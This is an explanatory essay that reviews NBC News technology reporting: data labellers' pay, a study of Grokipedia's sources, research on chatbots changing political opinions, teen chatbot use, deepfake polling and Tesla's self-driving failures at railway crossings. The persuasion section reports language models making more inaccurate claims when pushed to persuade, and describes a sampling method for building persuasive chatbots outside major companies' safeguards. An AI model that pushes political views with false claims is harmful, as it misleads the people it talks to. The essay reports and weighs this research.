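Two people are too few to establish what OpenAI paid in general. TechSpot wrote that the company used more than a thousand contractors in the United States, Latin America and Eastern Europe, and that all of them were paid $15 an hour. Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour* treats $15 as a minimum, which fits Savreux's "and up" better. It may have been the minimum only for Americans.

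In January 2023, the same month as the Koko dispute, Billy Perrigo of Time magazine had already reported lower pay among workers in Kenya who labelled data for OpenAI through a contractor called Sama. Most received $170 a month, plus bonuses of up to $70, according to a summary by BigDATAwire. After tax, this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, at a time when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52.

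The contractors in NBC's story therefore earned about ten times as much as the Kenyans, though this slightly overstates the difference because the Kenyan figures are after tax and the American one presumably is not. Living costs are also far lower in Nairobi than in Kansas City, so local wages are a better comparison. The Kenyans' take-home pay was slightly below the minimum wage for a receptionist, while $15 was about double the US federal minimum of $7.25. The jobs also differed. Sama's workers read and tagged descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter against such material, and Time reported that some found the work traumatic.

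Time had made the main point, that ChatGPT depended on poorly paid people whom its users never heard of, four months before NBC did. NBC found such workers in the United States, not just overseas, and let them explain what they thought of the job.

### Pay and skills since 2023

Companies have since recruited labellers from professions outside computing. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found Scale AI advertising for fact checkers and freelance writers. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in Glendale, California, answered one of the advertisements in the spring of 2024 and began working through Outlier, a platform for this work. She reads anonymised conversations between real people and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, and scores the chatbot's replies against a rubric, usually in half-hour blocks.

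Most of Partika's projects paid $17 to $20 an hour, 13% to 33% more than the $15 NBC reported. Part of the difference is inflation, and one journalist's earnings are weak evidence about the market. Partika called the income "incredibly helpful" and liked working whenever she had time, though such a job is easier for a freelancer to fit around other work than to live on.

Educated people were already doing labelling work before the newer advertisements appeared. Most of OpenAI's 40 early contractors had degrees, and so did Kumar. The newer advertisements call for more specific skills, such as checking a claim or editing a paragraph, probably because a chatbot's remaining mistakes are harder for an untrained reader to spot.

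OpenAI has become less open about who does the work. *Decoding Alignment* found no published information on how the company chose or prepared its labellers for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, or for later models. Most of what outsiders know about the labellers' pay therefore comes from workers who agreed to talk to reporters.

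## Chatbots, Elon Musk's companies and OpenAI, 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 NBC News was running AI stories that drew on published research, so anyone can compare them with the studies. Identifying which ones Ingram wrote takes some care. The David Ingram profile on Prowly, a media database for public relations staff, mixes up the NBC reporter and the KBMT editor in Texas. It gives the editor's job title and lists a story about a Beaumont business's donation for cancer screenings among national stories about Tesla and Waymo.

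Seventeen of the stories in the profile come from NBC's website, and nine of those concern Elon Musk or his companies. The one about Grokipedia, Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, is certainly the reporter's, because NBC published it under his byline on 20 November 2025. Two others, on political persuasion and on teenagers' use of chatbots, are probably his too, because they suit a technology reporter far better than a local editor. But a Prowly listing is weak evidence of who wrote a story.

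### Grokipedia and its sources

Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, which he had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Grok, xAI's language model, writes some of the articles and adapts others from Wikipedia. Ingram reported on an analysis from Cornell Tech, Cornell University's New York City campus, that found 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront in Grokipedia.

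For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, or 99.8% of the site, in the three days after its launch. They matched these by title with Wikipedia articles and scored how similar the texts were, with 1 meaning practically the same. The 56% of Grokipedia articles that carried a notice crediting Wikipedia averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that reproduced Wikipedia's wording, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

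To judge the sources, the researchers used a list on which Wikipedia's editors sort 880 websites by reliability and blacklist the worst.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of "generally reliable" sites | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations of "generally unreliable" sites | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, only for articles without a Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

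The Stormfront count, which made the headline, is among the least informative results. The study's percentages imply that Grokipedia had roughly 40 million citations, so Stormfront accounted for about one in a million. An article might also cite the forum to document what its members wrote, and the count doesn't distinguish that from relying on it for facts. The table is better evidence that Grokipedia had lower standards. Triedman and Mantzarlis also point to an example of careless use, an article on the "Clinton body count" conspiracy theory that cites the conspiracy website InfoWars twice with no warning about its reliability.

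Because Wikipedia's editors drew up the list and Musk disputes their judgment, the researchers repeated the comparison with ratings that combine several expert assessments of news sites. The lowest-rated sites made up three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a commercial arm of the foundation behind Wikipedia. The paper discloses this and states that he did the research independently. The data and code are public, so anyone can redo the count.

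The study does not show that Grokipedia misled anyone. The researchers did not check whether its claims were true, and few people may have been reading it when Ingram's story appeared. The web analytics company Similarweb reported that US visits peaked at over 460,000 the day after the launch and had fallen to about 35,000 a day by the second week of November.

The risk is easier to see in the 1,050 citations of users' conversations with Grok, which also writes Grokipedia. One of them supports a sentence about Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister. A user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him, and Grok ended its answer by calling the dirt "some solid, some speculative". Other chatbots can pass such material on to people who never visit the site. In January 2026, The Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was citing Grokipedia.

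Ingram's story also compared individual articles. Wikipedia's article on Adolf Hitler mentions the Holocaust in its first paragraph, while Grokipedia's did not mention it until after 13,000 words. Grokipedia also used the phrase "advancement of peoples of European descent" in place of terms such as "white nationalist". xAI answered NBC's request for comment with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", and did not address the figures. Musk had already said the overlap with Wikipedia was deliberate, because his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's top million articles and change them.

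### Chatbots and political opinions

NBC's story on persuasion covered a paper in the journal Science, under a headline about chatbots using inaccurate information to change political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had released an earlier version, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in July 2025. They ran three experiments on 76,977 adults in the UK, using models that included OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3.

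Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted with a language model, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The final ratings differed by an average of 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants kept between 36% and 42% of the change.

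The researchers also varied how the models argued. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the participant, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals on a sample, rated 81% of the claims accurate. But accuracy fell when the models tried to supply more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move people by 15.9 points. In those conversations, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation,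 and 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

The researchers found some evidence that the false claims were not what persuaded people, although a reader could easily conclude otherwise from NBC's headline. When they told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect of falsehood unless it was very large. Across all the experiments, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

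It is also uncertain how much of this would happen outside an experiment. The participants were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose a long, demanding argument about politics with a chatbot. The researchers measured opinions, not votes. The newest models they tested date from the first half of 2025, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current ones.

A more worrying result came from a small, freely available model. The researchers had it write at least 12 versions of each reply and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. They concluded that people with little computing power could build persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on the big companies' models. That may be right, but the second model was a version of GPT-4o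 that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, so anyone copying their method exactly would still need OpenAI.

### How many teenagers use chatbots

NBC's story on teenagers reported a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) describes an online poll of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025. According to iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025), 28% said they used chatbots every day. The poll found that 64% had used a chatbot and 16% used one several times a day or almost constantly.

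The polling company Ipsos found the teenagers through parents on a panel that it had recruited mainly by random sampling of home addresses. The sample was therefore not limited to AI enthusiasts, and 28% is a good estimate of what American teenagers would say about themselves. Pew had not asked about overall chatbot use before, so the figure can't be used to identify a trend.

Daily use does not measure harm either. A girl who checks her algebra with ChatGPT each evening counts the same as a boy who spends three hours confiding in a character on Character.ai, a service that lets users talk to invented personalities. ChatGPT was by far the most popular chatbot; 59% of teenagers had used it, compared with 9% for Character.ai. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that just over half had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, and 12% had got emotional support from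 one. Emotional support is the use that deserves most attention after the Koko dispute, but the percentage does not show whether it did the teenagers any good.

The differences between groups may matter more than the overall figure. Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of teenagers in households with incomes below $75,000 had used Character.ai, twice the share in better-off homes. About a third of Black and Hispanic teenagers used some chatbot daily, compared with 22% of white teenagers. If chatbots that imitate friends turn out to be harmful, poorer families will probably bear more of the harm.

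### Deepfakes

Ingram also reported in October 2025 on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, videos or recordings that imitate real people. His report used polling from a Boston University researcher, probably the survey in the university's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025). Ipsos carried out that survey online in August 2025.

In the survey, 84% of Americans agreed that people should be protected from unauthorised AI copies of their voice and appearance. The same share wanted clear labels on AI-generated posts, and 81% wanted to require social media platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes as they do pirated music. Republicans and Democrats differed little. Support was lowest, at 75%, for a right to license one's voice and likeness for AI training. Susanna Lee, who worked on the survey, thought people were more comfortable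 with protection from harm than with ownership rights.

These majorities are large, but the statements were easy to agree with because each proposed a protection and none included a drawback, such as a platform mistakenly taking down a parody of a politician. The survey is good evidence that deepfakes are unpopular in both parties. It had no question about whether a deepfake had ever fooled or hurt the respondents, so it cannot show how common the harm is.

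Congress had already passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It punishes people who post intimate images without consent, including deepfakes. Senators from both parties had also introduced the No Fakes Act, which would force platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes more generally.

### Tesla at railway crossings

Some of the NBC stories in the Prowly profile are about AI that can injure people directly. In 2025 NBC reported that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software sometimes failed to stop at railway crossings. Despite its name, the software needs a driver ready to take over. NBC's reporters had reviewed dozens of complaints from drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, told them it had spoken to Tesla about the problem.

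After NBC's review of the complaints, senators sent a letter calling for an investigation. A month after the first story, NBC reported that Full Self-Driving was under investigation over the incidents. The timing suggests that the reporting helped, but the regulator had been talking to Tesla before the first story appeared and might have opened an investigation anyway.

Dozens of complaints are enough to show that the failure was not an isolated event, but they cannot establish how often it happened. That would require a count of the crossings Teslas passed safely with the software on, and drivers do not file complaints about those. Even a low rate could matter, since a single failure can put a car in front of a train.
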